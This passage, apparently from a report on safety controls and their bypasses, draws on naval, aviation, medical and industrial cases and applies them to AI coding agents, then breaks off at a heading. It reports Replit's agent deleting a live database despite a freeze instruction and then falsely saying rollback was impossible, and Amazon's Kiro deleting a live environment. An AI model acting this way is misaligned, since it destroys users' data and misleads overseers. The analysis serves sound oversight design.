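The destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died. Its crew steered with touch screens that could run in a computer-assisted mode or a backup manual mode. ProPublica reporters Miller, Rose and colleagues found that the system had raised alerts on 63 occasions that August, about three a day. Most were about the steering and were quickly fixed. The captain had come to distrust the system and often ordered the backup mode, which gave him more direct control. He did so again at about 4:35 on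 the morning of the collision, after another false alarm. According to Gizmodo, he told the NTSB that this was not standard procedure.

The backup mode also removed a safeguard. In computer-assisted mode, transferring steering from one station to another required a button press at both. In backup mode, a sailor at another station could take over the steering without anyone at the current station pressing a button. The designers had allowed this so that sailors elsewhere on the ship could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

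About 45 minutes later, the captain told the helmsman to keep steering and another sailor to take over the speed controls. During the transfer, the steering went to the second sailor's station as well. The helmsman turned the wheel, nothing happened, and he reported a loss of steering. Only a small box of green text on each screen showed who had control. The second sailor then slowed one propeller without realising that the other was still running fast, and the ship swung to the left. It hit the tanker 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's report.

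The risk was hard to spot in advance. Miller and colleagues report that the manual on board was three years out of date and that the Navy's own manual left out details of some manoeuvres. The Navy's database of major equipment problems contained no report about the system until after the collision, partly because crews dealt with faults by restarting the system. The U.S. Navy found that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to use the controls when steering failed.

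Investigators agree on most of the sequence but not on what to blame. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and procedures, and listed the backup mode as a contributing factor. In its full findings, reprinted by the boating magazine PassageMaker, it added that the touch screens' design made the crew's errors more likely and that pressing an emergency override button would have restored control and probably avoided the collision. A Navy spokesman told ProPublica that there was "no single cause" and pointed to complacency and disregard for the rules. Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, in *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), attributed the sudden turn to missteps after the crew transferred the propulsion controls.

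Whichever account is right, the captain had a sound reason for wanting less automation but could not have known everything he was giving up. According to Naval Technology, the NTSB recommended that such ships use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. That would restore the safeguard, but captains would still have a reason to avoid those modes if the false alarms continued.

### Checks that depended on the same assumption

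On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Several checks should have prevented this. Aircraft entering the no-fly zone had to switch to a common radio frequency and a new identification code, which other aircraft could check electronically. The crew of an AWACS, an aircraft that carries a large radar and directs others, tracked everyone in the zone. The fighters had orders to enter first that day and look for hostile aircraft.

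The helicopters had entered the zone about an hour before the fighters. According to a chronology in Stars and Stripes (1994), their radios were still on the frequency for use outside the zone. New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* reports that they were also using the wrong identification code for the zone, and that the controllers did not tell them. Nobody had switched these checks off in a single decision. Snook explains what happened as practical drift, in which each unit had adopted habits that worked while it operated on its own.

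On this flight, the units did depend on one another. The helicopters were heading for Erbil, deep in the zone, and the AWACS crew didn't know the code word for the town and didn't look it up. As the fighters arrived, mountains hid the helicopters from the radar. When the fighters checked in at 11:05, the AWACS crew did not mention any helicopters.

The radio and the identification code both depended on friendly aircraft changing their settings when they entered the zone, so they were less separate than they looked. The helicopters had not changed theirs, so the fighter pilots could not reach them by radio or rely on the code to recognise them. Radio silence then appeared to confirm the result of the code check. The pilots looked at the helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi ones.

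An assumption shared by two checks can matter more than the quality of either check. If two checks each fail in 10 per cent of cases and their failures are independent, both fail in 1 per cent of cases. If half of each check's failures come from the same false assumption and the rest are independent, both fail in about 5.3 per cent of cases.

The Air Force's investigators faulted the fighter pilots, the AWACS crew and the commanders who had not integrated the Army's helicopters into air operations, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 77656*. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of that investigation by Congress's audit office, the GAO, noted that the investigators focused on problems of command and control, including what individuals did not know. One officer was court-martialled and acquitted, and ten others received letters of reprimand, admonition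 or counselling, according to the GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998). The Pentagon also ordered a major overhaul of AWACS procedures and training, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. That overhaul was more likely than punishing individuals to change how the units worked together.

By May 2005, Formosa's factory in Delaware City had chained its reactor valves shut with two locks and given the keys to two different operators. One day, the control room operator handed their key to the operator who was cleaning a reactor. That operator went to the wrong reactor, undid both locks and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. The second lock was supposed to add a second person's judgement, but because one operator had both keys, that operator's mistake about location was enough to undo both locks.

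With a coding agent, a user's approval and an automated review can depend on the same assumption. If the agent describes a live database as a test copy and both the user and the reviewer rely on that, the second check adds little.

### Two AI agents with access to live systems

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs called SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not recover the data by rolling back to an earlier version, but he tried and recovered it.

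Lemkin had added his own rule to the product's controls, but the rule existed only as text in a conversation. The agent still had the access it needed to delete the data, and Lemkin complained that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

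Lemkin and Masad did not disagree about what had happened, but why the agent acted as it did is less clear. The agent's explanation was that it had panicked. That is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour whether or not the account is true. The cause Replit could fix was the agent's access to the live database.

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. In February 2026, the newspaper reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The agent decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said that an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with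 any other tool or a manual command. It added that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the outage affected only a cost-tracking service in one region.

These accounts are compatible. The excess permissions would have let a person delete the environment by hand. But an engineer may hold such permissions for years without using them, because deleting a live system to fix a fault would seem absurd, while an agent working under the same role may try it. Even if the permissions were no broader in December than before, an agent was now using them. Amazon said that it had since added safeguards, including compulsory peer review for access to live systems.

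### The warning signs

The six cases suggest eight signs that a workaround is becoming dangerous.

| Sign | Where it appeared | What to look for with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The bypass has no end date | Guam | An allow-rule or mode that has outlasted the job it was for |
| Others think the control is on | Illiopolis, Iraq | Colleagues who can't say which agents run without prompts |
| Two safeguards rest on one assumption | Iraq, Delaware City | Checks that all rely on the agent's description of a file or database |
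| A routine bypass meets a rare condition | Guam, Iraq | New passwords, live data or longer unattended runs under old settings |
| The setting removes more than the user needs | USS John S. McCain | A user who can't name the other checks it turns off |
| People bypass the control before learning why it acted | Illiopolis | A switch to bypass mode straight after a block |
| The same bypass has already caused a near miss | Illiopolis | An incident report whose remedy is overdue |
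| Only an instruction protects against serious harm | Illiopolis, Replit | "Do not delete" in a prompt, with deletion rights still in place |

Settings and logs show some of these signs, such as the age of an allow-rule or a change of mode straight after a block. To find others, an investigator has to talk to people. It takes a few minutes to ask three colleagues separately whether a particular control is on, and conflicting answers are themselves a warning sign.

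A rare condition is the hardest sign to spot, because it hasn't happened yet. It helps to ask what situation the control was meant for and when that situation could next arise. The FAA announced on 7 July 1997 that the radio beam on Guam would be out of service until 12 September, so it knew that pilots would have less help judging their height for two months. That was a good moment to ask which other protections against flying too low were switched off. For an AI agent, similar moments include a new model version, a move from test data to customer data, and the departure of the person who set up the bypass.

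The near miss deserves the fastest response because it is the only sign that shows, without speculation, that people can misuse the bypass under real working conditions. The absence of an end date is much weaker evidence by itself. Before the Guam crash, the FAA had also taken the same kind of warning system out of service at Aspen, Colorado, because the mountains caused so many false alerts, but it had told pilots, so they knew not to rely on it.

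### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study bypasses that ended badly and seldom see the harmless ones, so their reports can't show how well a warning sign distinguishes between the two. Suppose 10,000 bypasses are in use, ten lead to disaster, and none of those ten had an end date. The ten accident reports would be the same whether 6,000 or 500 of the harmless bypasses also had no end date. With 6,000, a bypass without an end date has a 0.17 per cent chance of disaster, hardly more than the overall 0.1 per cent. With 500, the chance is about 2 per cent.

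The number of weakened controls that an organisation finds depends on how closely it looks. After the Guam crash, the FAA checked the systems that had not been involved in an accident and reported that all but two of 192 were working properly. If so, Guam's near-total suppression was unusual, which makes it more useful as a warning sign. But a closer review by September 1997 found altitudes set incorrectly at three facilities, two of them by hundreds of feet.

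Accident reports also leave out the bypasses that helped. Borden provided the emergency hose at Illiopolis to prevent a release of toxic gas, and the McCain's backup mode could save a ship whose bridge had been hit. If an operator had once used the hose to stop a reactor from overheating, there would have been no explosion and so no Chemical Safety Board report.

Hindsight bias distorts the evidence further, because people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A redesign that is 22 days overdue looks reckless after the factory has exploded, but organisations miss many safety deadlines without any accident following. The disagreement over the McCain arose even though investigators had recordings and data logs, because they still had to judge which of many contributing conditions to call the cause.

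A lab or deployer can reduce both problems with its own records. It can mix bypasses that preceded an incident with similar ones that didn't, remove the outcomes, and ask people who don't know the cases to rate how dangerous each one was. If the reviewers rate both groups alike, the signs they are using don't predict incidents in that setting. The comparison should include bypasses that prevented harm. These rarely lead to an incident report, so the lab will have to ask users about them.

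## Deciding when to forbid a bypass

A bypass that shows several of these warning signs calls for a response, and the obvious one is a ban, which can take three forms. A written rule forbids the bypass but leaves people able to do it. A hard stop makes the bypass impossible. The deployer can also act against whoever supplies the means of defeating the control, such as the maker of a browser extension that clicks "allow" whenever an agent requests permission.

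Each kind of prohibition has its own weakness. A written rule works only while people remember it and someone notices breaches. The rule at Illiopolis didn't stop an operator from using the emergency hose without permission. A hard stop doesn't rely on memory, but it also blocks people with a good reason to go ahead. Action against a product doesn't stop people from building their own version.

### A hard stop that changed prescribing and delayed treatment

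Patients who take warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to have bleeding complications. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, considered this one of the very few drug interactions known to matter, which made it a good candidate for a ban.

In a trial published in 2010, Strom's team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. The ordering software contained no AI. In the control group, an order for both drugs led to a call from a pharmacist, as it already did. In the other group, the computer blocked the order unless the clinician certified, through a deliberately inconvenient process, that the patient needed both. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because a determined clinician could still get past it alone.

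The team counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 per cent) with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5 per cent) without it. Few other measures to reduce ignored alerts have had so large an effect.

After six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial. The block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, none of them came to harm. The board had at first refused to allow the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that denying it to the control group would be unethical.

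It is hard to judge from these numbers whether the board was right to stop. If the block had performed no better than standard practice, its 194 alerts would have produced about 26 desired responses, so it added about 85, or roughly 21 changed orders for each delayed treatment. But the result measures what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled. If one in 100 of those changed orders would otherwise have led to a serious bleed, the block prevented about one bleed and delayed four treatments. If one in ten would have, it prevented eight or nine. Four delays are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 5 per cent of alerts.

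The measure of success would count giving up on a drug the patient urgently needed as a desired response, just like avoiding a dangerous combination. This flaw matters for any hard stop, and it means the 57.2 per cent mixes dangers caught with false blocks. The ten-minute limit may also have made the block look more effective than it was, since a pharmacist's call could have changed an order in the control group after the ten minutes had passed.

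A companion trial by Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested a milder measure. It assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts about combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. One alert required a response, and the other did not. Clinicians acted as desired on 25 per cent of the first kind and 28 per cent of the second. The confidence interval is wide enough to allow for a moderate benefit, and clinicians may have found this drug pair easier to justify than the one in the other trial. Still, the result gives a lab little reason to expect that adding an "I understand" button would make a permission prompt much more effective.

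### How users avoid a hard stop

The Philadelphia trial covered one drug pair. Powers and colleagues (2018) systematically reviewed 32 articles on hard stops in patient record systems. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises their results. Most of the studies found an improvement in what the hospital was trying to change. Four compared hard stops with soft stops, which let the user continue after entering a reason, and three favoured the hard stop. None compared how often the two kinds led to harm, so the review can't show whether the delays in Philadelphia were unusual.

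Ten studies asked what users thought, and three found poor acceptance. In one, a hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a standard note. The recording rate didn't rise, and doctors said they avoided the standard note because of the block. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. In the third, many clinicians took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when their answers contradicted each other.

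False answers can be worse than overrides, because an override accurately records that somebody went ahead, while an invented value puts false information in the record, and the next doctor may act on it. A coding agent that demands a written reason before a risky command would also invite made-up answers. Log entries that all read "needed for task" would look like compliance, but reviewers couldn't learn from them why people went ahead.

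The studies that reported better acceptance of hard stops attributed it to involving users, revising the design several times and responding quickly to complaints. One study attributed it to the stop appearing rarely. Hospitals also choose carefully what to block, so these results don't suggest that making every alert a hard stop would work. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Even at 49 per cent, a hospital with 1,000 alerts a week would have 490 overrides. If only a tenth of those were justified, hard stops would obstruct 49 treatments a week that patients need.

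Such obstruction does the most harm in emergencies. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes emergency departments where requiring a pharmacist's authorisation for certain drugs dangerously delayed treatment. The departments then added an emergency override and kept the pharmacist's review for cases that could wait. This account is second-hand, but it describes the same problem that ended the Philadelphia trial.

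### Banning a product that defeats driver monitoring

Cars with partial automation steer themselves and keep their distance from other traffic, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The car therefore needs a way to check that the driver is paying attention. Tesla's Autopilot used to do this with a sensor in the steering wheel that detected slight turns, and the car displayed a reminder if the sensor detected none.

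A company sold a device called the Autopilot Buddy, which suppressed these reminders. In 2018, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* explains that the product's main function was to disable a safety feature, which could endanger other road users as well as customers. The makers had said the device was only for use on tracks. NHTSA gave them until 29 June 2018 to certify that they had stopped marketing and selling it in the United States.

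Eight years later, the monitoring used a camera inside the car, and drivers were still defeating it. In June 2026, WinFuture's *Tesla Full Self-Driving* (2026) reported that some drivers had responded to a stricter software update by using decoys that the camera registered as an attentive person. Two months later, *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) described drivers who post videos of themselves sleeping or playing video games at the wheel. One boasted of beating the eye-tracking camera.

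These reports don't prove that the 2018 order failed. People post such videos to attract attention, so we can't tell from them how common the practice is, and NHTSA's advisory doesn't include the number of people who used the device before the order. Taking a ready-made device off the market may have kept down the number of people who bypass the control, since using it required no skill. But some drivers evidently still wanted to look away from the road and still had other ways to do it.

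In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into a different kind of product, openpilot, a driving system that owners add to their cars. The five crashes under investigation, all into stopped vehicles, killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The investigation is not a ban. Openpilot does the driving rather than just silencing a warning, and banning a product with a substantial use of its own takes more away from its users than banning one whose main purpose is to defeat a control.

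### Drivers who learned the timing of the reminders

Drivers can also weaken a control without buying or building anything. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation, who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The researchers came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Autopilot still relied on the steering-wheel sensor. If a driver ignored the first reminder, the car added sounds, then slowed down and made automatic steering unavailable for the rest of the trip. This last step, called a lockout, is a hard stop.

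The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 reminders. From the first week to the fourth, first-stage reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while those that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers were learning to respond before the consequences became unpleasant, but they were not learning to pay more attention. In the periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9. Tracking only escalated reminders would have shown a 64 per cent improvement.

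The sensor also gave drivers a poor idea of what the control was for. In 52 per cent of first-stage reminders where the video showed drivers' hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the reminder began. These drivers had followed the instruction to keep their hands on the wheel but hadn't moved it enough for the sensor to detect them. Drivers in this situation learn to nudge the wheel, and a stricter penalty for failing to nudge it gives them no extra reason to watch the road.

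The lockouts were rarer and harder to interpret. Four drivers had 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. The weekly number fell from nine to four, then two, then one. Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts deter serious misuse at the time and later. A lockout certainly ended the misuse of automatic steering on that trip. Three of the four drivers tried without success to turn it back on, in two cases within two seconds. The later effect is less certain, because there was no comparison group and a driver who has learned the timing will also have fewer lockouts.

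It is also unclear whether the roads became safer. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), longer lapses of attention carry more risk, but short lapses may become so frequent that the moments of attention between them have little value. IIHS also reports a study of 29 people driving Volvos with partial automation. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than off, even in the group whose cars had updated attention reminders.

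### A test for a ban

A ban is most valuable when nobody can repair the harm. If mistakes are reversible, a deployer can let people act and correct the few bad results afterwards. The case for a ban is also stronger when the harm falls on people who didn't agree to the risk. A developer who risks losing an afternoon of their own work can decide whether the time saved is worth it, but a driver who bypasses driver monitoring also endangers people in other cars.

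The third argument for a ban is that users rarely have a legitimate need for the bypass, but it's easy to exaggerate how rare that need is. A few specialists may routinely need a bypass that looks indefensible to a manager. In the Philadelphia hospitals, about 300 patients a year still received both drugs after the trial, and Strom said that this was sometimes warranted, for instance in patients with HIV.

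However, a ban can block a bypass needed in an emergency, and people may carry on in secret, like the Swedish physicians who consulted unauthorised chatbots. Hidden use can affect whether a ban is worthwhile. Suppose a team bypasses a control 100 times a year. Four of these bypasses each cause damage that takes 100 hours to repair, and the other 96 each save two hours of legitimate work. Without a ban, the team spends 400 hours on repairs. If everyone obeys a ban, the team loses 192 hours of work instead, so the ban is worthwhile.

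If 30 per cent of the bypasses move to personal accounts without logs or backups, where repairs take 300 hours, the ban results in 360 hours of damage and 134 hours of lost work. That is worse than doing nothing. With these figures, a ban is worthwhile only if fewer than about 21 per cent of bypasses move to such accounts. This assumes that dangerous and harmless bypasses are equally likely to move, which a deployer would have to check.

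A deployer can bring these considerations together by asking six questions about each action:

1. Does the control catch enough harm to be worth protecting?
2. Can anyone undo the harm, and has anybody tested that?
3. Who would suffer it, and did they accept the risk?
4. How often do people have a legitimate need for the bypass, and how long can they wait?
5. Can the system distinguish the harmful action from the legitimate one?
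6. What will people do instead?

If the answer to the first question is no, the deployer should fix or replace the control before punishing anyone for avoiding it. Otherwise, a ban is justified if the harm is irreversible or falls on people who didn't accept it, and if legitimate users seldom need the bypass or can wait for a second person. If some of them can't wait, the ban should include an emergency route from the first day.

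The answers to the fifth and sixth questions determine which kind of ban to use. A hard stop suits an action that software can recognise reliably. If software can't do this, a hard stop will block a lot of safe work, and a written rule may be the best option. Action against a product makes sense when one supplier helps many people defeat the control and the product does little else. In all three cases, people need an acceptable way to finish the job, or they will turn to a worse one.

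To answer the fourth question, someone who knows the work can judge whether each use in a random sample of past uses of the bypass was legitimate. If none of 100 was, the share of legitimate uses is probably below 3 per cent. The sample won't include emergencies that haven't happened yet, so the deployer should also ask users what would force them to use the bypass.

### Three actions by an AI agent

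The test gives different results for three actions a coding agent might take. The table assumes the control has a good catch rate.

| | Sending secrets outside the company | Deleting production data | Editing a local file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | The company can replace passwords but can't recall customer records | Only with a working backup | Usually, from a saved earlier version |
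| Who suffers? | Customers and staff | Customers | Mostly the developer |
| Legitimate need | Rare, except for logging in to known services | Regular and sometimes urgent | Constant |
| Can software recognise it? | Often, by destination | Yes, if live and test data are separate | Yes, by location |
| What might people do instead? | Use a personal account | Run the command by hand | Switch off every prompt |
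| Decision | Forbid with a hard stop | Forbid the agent to do it alone | Allow, except for a few files |

**Secrets** include passwords, access keys and confidential records. The ban on sending them outside the company should depend on the destination, because a total ban would stop ordinary work such as logging in to a cloud service, which requires the agent to send a key. The agent may send a service's own key to that service, but nothing confidential anywhere else. A sandbox with a short list of permitted addresses can enforce much of this. Adding a new supplier to the list is rarely urgent, so a developer can usually wait for a colleague's approval.

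The list can't cover everything. Developers may need a public code-sharing site, for example, even though passwords can easily be leaked there. For such sites, the deployer has to rely on an automated reviewer and a written rule. The reviewer will miss some attempts, as it did in Anthropic's tests. Developers also need an approved way to share confidential files with outside partners, or some will use their own email accounts.

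**Production data** means the live records that a company's customers depend on. A complete ban on deleting it would be a mistake, because a customer may ask the company to erase their records, and an engineer may have to remove corrupted entries before they spread. The danger is that an agent deletes data with approval from only one person or from no one. Telling the agent not to delete anything is not enough, as Lemkin found with Replit. The deployer can instead remove the agent's permission to delete live data and have it prepare the deletion for two people to check and run.

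The second person should check the database directly instead of relying on the agent's description, and they have to be available when something goes wrong. If approval takes 40 minutes at night and corrupted entries reach every customer's account in 10, the ban will cause the kind of delay that stopped the Philadelphia trial. A deployer can test whether approval is fast enough by timing rehearsals, including one at three in the morning.

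Edits to local files need lighter controls. A coding agent that can't edit files can't do its job, and most development teams keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo a bad edit in a few minutes. Blocking edits outright, or even prompting for each one, would give developers a strong reason to switch off all the prompts at once, including any that protect secrets and live data.

Some local files still need a block that users can't bypass. These include files with no saved earlier version, such as the only copy of a set of measurements, and the settings file that determines what the agent may do without asking. An edit to the settings file is easy to reverse, but it can remove the checks on every other action until someone notices. Developers rarely need the agent to change that file, and they can edit it themselves.

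## Permitting a bypass on conditions and assigning responsibility

A deployer can allow a bypass on conditions, rather than banning it or leaving the decision to each user. Process plants, airlines and hospitals have done this for decades with non-AI controls. Their rules differ in who gives permission and how long it lasts, and these differences are useful to anyone writing such rules for an AI agent.

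### Bypass permits in process plants

Many chemical plants and refineries have a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, controllers and valves that automatically shuts equipment down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. Engineers sometimes have to disable part of it while the plant is running, perhaps to replace a faulty sensor. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes the conditions under which the international standard IEC 61511 allows this. The plant may keep running only if a hazard analysis has shown that compensating measures (substitute safeguards) are in place and reduce the risk enough. Operators must know the maximum time the bypass may last, and the bypass switch needs a key, a password or similar protection.

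Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Bypass and Override* quotes further clauses, under which every bypass must be authorised, visibly indicated and logged, and should leave the alarms and manual shutdown working. If the automatic shutdown is off, an operator can then still see the pressure rise and stop the plant by hand.

Companies set the time limits themselves. Chevron's *Bypassing Critical Protections* (2018) allows 72 hours, after which the bypass must go through the procedure for permanent changes to the plant. The fertiliser company Mosaic's *Critical EHS Device Bypass Permit* allows seven days, after which a new permit is required. Weekly renewal keeps a bypass visible, but a team can go on renewing it out of habit. Under Chevron's rule, someone must decide whether the plant has in effect changed.

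Chevron also forbids bypassing a critical protection to keep production going when the plant is behaving abnormally, because staff are then most tempted to bypass it and most need it. The control room has a register of every bypass, which anyone there can read, whatever their role. When nothing else can detect the same danger, a qualified person must watch continuously and be able to provide the same level of protection by hand. When the work is over, someone must confirm that the control functions again. Sensor tests of up to 30 minutes are exempt if the staff stay in constant contact, follow a written procedure and have no other bypass active in the area.

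The same-level rule would be hard to meet with an AI agent. If a developer switches off an automated reviewer, a promise to read every command is a poor substitute, given how few dangerous commands people caught in Anthropic's experiment.

A permit's value also depends on the person who signs it. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), warns in *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* that time pressure on authorisers leads to a "seems OK to proceed" mindset. AIChE recommends inspecting any substitute device before the bypass starts, and CCPS recommends reassessing permits that run for many hours, because conditions around the equipment may have changed. These recommendations come from engineers' experience rather than measured effects, but AIChE also lists accidents that followed badly managed bypasses, including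 one in which the approver lacked training and there was no substitute safeguard.

### Shelving an alarm

When an alarm goes off without reason, an operator can use a lighter procedure and shelve it, which hides it for a set time. According to exida's *Alarm Shelving Relieve the Symptoms of Nuisance Alarms*, the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 now require control systems to offer shelving. A shelved alarm keeps working in the background, whereas the system stops processing a disabled alarm, as OPC Foundation's *Alarms* explains.

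The rules for shelving alarms vary by product. In AVEVA's software, the operator must choose a period and enter a comment (AVEVA, *Shelve and unshelve alarms at runtime*). Siemens's WinCC OA restores the alarm when a timer runs out, logs who shelved it, and displays the number of shelved alarms on a dashboard (WinCC OA, *Alarm shelving and suppression*). In Rubicon Water's software, an operator can extend the period, but the maximum still runs from the first shelving, so the operator can't keep renewing it indefinitely (Rubicon Water, *Shelving and Unshelving Alarms in the Alarm List*).

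exida reports that many plants hesitate to let operators shelve alarms. An operator could certainly hide a real warning this way. But one who can't shelve a nuisance alarm may simply learn to ignore it, which leaves no record and has no time limit. A better reason for caution is how some products grant permission. In WinCC OA, the right to acknowledge an alarm also allows a user to shelve it, suppress it at the source or put it into maintenance mode. Those actions carry different risks, so a deployer should grant them separately.

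Claude Code's "don't ask again" answer is as convenient as shelving but has no timer. A coding agent could instead offer "don't ask again for two hours" and show how many such exemptions are active.

### Broken equipment on aircraft and emergency access to patient files

Airliners may take off with some equipment out of order. The regulator approves a master list for each aircraft type, and each airline draws up its own minimum equipment list, which can't be more lenient. The airline's list states which items may be inoperative, for how long, and what mechanics or pilots must do to compensate. In the United States, airlines have three, ten or 120 days to repair most items, depending on the category. Mechanics record the fault in the aircraft's log and usually put a placard beside the affected control.

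The main advantage of this arrangement is that engineers work out the conditions months or years in advance, so a captain with 200 passengers waiting doesn't have to judge whether the flight is safe without a certain pump. That takes much of the pressure off the authoriser.

Hospitals need to let doctors open patient records without prior approval, because nobody can predict which doctor will need which record in an emergency. Many record systems therefore have a "break the glass" function. A doctor who isn't on the patient's care team enters a reason and gets access at once, and privacy staff can review the entry later. American health privacy rules require hospitals to have a procedure for emergency access to electronic records.

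Reviewing emergency access afterwards works only if such access is rare. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg examined a hospital system in which staff used it too often for it to be an exception. The logs were too large, and the stated reasons too uninformative, to check for misuse. If staff use emergency access 500 times a day and a privacy officer can check 20 of the entries, someone who looks up a neighbour's file has a 96 per cent chance of escaping review.

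| | Plant bypass permit | Alarm shelving | Minimum equipment list | Emergency record access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoriser | A named manager, beforehand | The operator, within set limits | Regulator and airline, long beforehand | The doctor alone |
| Reason | Repair, testing or start-up | An alarm that needs no action | A listed fault | Urgent care |
| Expiry | Hours or days | A timer | A repair deadline | Set by the hospital |
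| Substitute safeguard | Another device or a qualified person | The list of shelved alarms | The procedure for that item | Later review |
| Record | Permit and register | User, time and often a comment | Aircraft log and placard | User, patient and reason |

Later review is weakest as a substitute for patient files, because it can't prevent improper access when it happens. It can still deter snooping, because the log records which doctor opened the file. It would be a bad model for an AI agent that might delete a customer database, because the review would start after the data was gone.

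### False terrain warnings since 2023

The aviation industry has recently had to make rules for a bypass that crews needed before any procedure existed. Since 2023, spoofing, the transmission of counterfeit satellite-navigation signals, has increasingly affected airliners near conflict zones. The look-ahead function of their terrain warning systems compares the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the ground. If the position is false, the system may give a "pull up" warning when no mountain is near.

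By the summer of 2024, spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day, five times as many as earlier that year, according to OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024). OPSGROUP is an association of people who work in international flight operations, and its workgroup had 950 participants. They called the number of false alerts "astounding" and considered degraded terrain warnings their greatest safety concern. They also saw an increasing "normalization of risk", the process Vaughan described at NASA. About 70 per cent of nearly 2,000 crew members who answered a survey rated their concern as very high or extreme, although worried crews were probably more likely to answer.

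Pilots had no good choice when GPS interference set off false terrain warnings. According to FAA's *GPS Interference*, they could ignore the warnings or carry out the mandatory evasive manoeuvre, and nobody in the cockpit could mute or turn down the spoken alarm. Some pilots followed the warnings, and EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2024), from the European Union's aviation regulator, reports steep climbs that crews had not coordinated with air traffic control. Pull-up alerts also take priority over alerts about other aircraft, so a crew climbing in response to a false pull-up alert might get less warning of an aircraft above.

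The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) advised crews to inhibit the look-ahead function at cruising altitude, provided that their airline had approved the procedure. This bypass adds little risk during cruise, because an airliner at 35,000 feet is above every mountain on earth and b in the harm formula is practically zero. But b rises as soon as the aircraft descends, whether to land or because the cabin has lost pressure over high ground. The start of the descent is therefore a better expiry for the bypass than a fixed number of minutes.

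Switching the function back on may not restore the protection. OPSGROUP found that terrain warning systems did not work correctly even once the real signal had returned after spoofing, and that a satellite receiver could look normal while still holding false data. Crews therefore need a way to confirm their position without satellites before relying on the warnings again. Chevron's check that a control works after a bypass serves the same purpose.

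EASA's 2024 bulletin recommended that airlines train their crews, follow the manufacturers' instructions, and have pilots check their position by other means and report interference. It also recommended that airlines not fly into a known spoofing area with a faulty backup to satellite navigation, even if they could normally fly with that fault, except for a single flight to reach a repair station. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) keeps that limit and adds standard phrases for pilots and controllers. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the FAA added cockpit procedures to its own guide in March 2026 and that the guide lists false terrain warnings among the signs of interference.

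EASA's recommendations are not mandatory, and airlines still have to turn them into procedures. EASA recommends that airlines use recorded flight data to identify spoofing. The same recordings could provide a direct test of the bypass by showing whether crews had restored the look-ahead function before descending.

A ten-day deadline for repairing broken equipment assumes that the other navigation systems work, and spoofing can make that assumption false before the ten days are up. Similarly, permission to run an AI agent without prompts on test data should end as soon as the agent gains access to live data, even if the permit has not expired.

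### A permit for an AI agent

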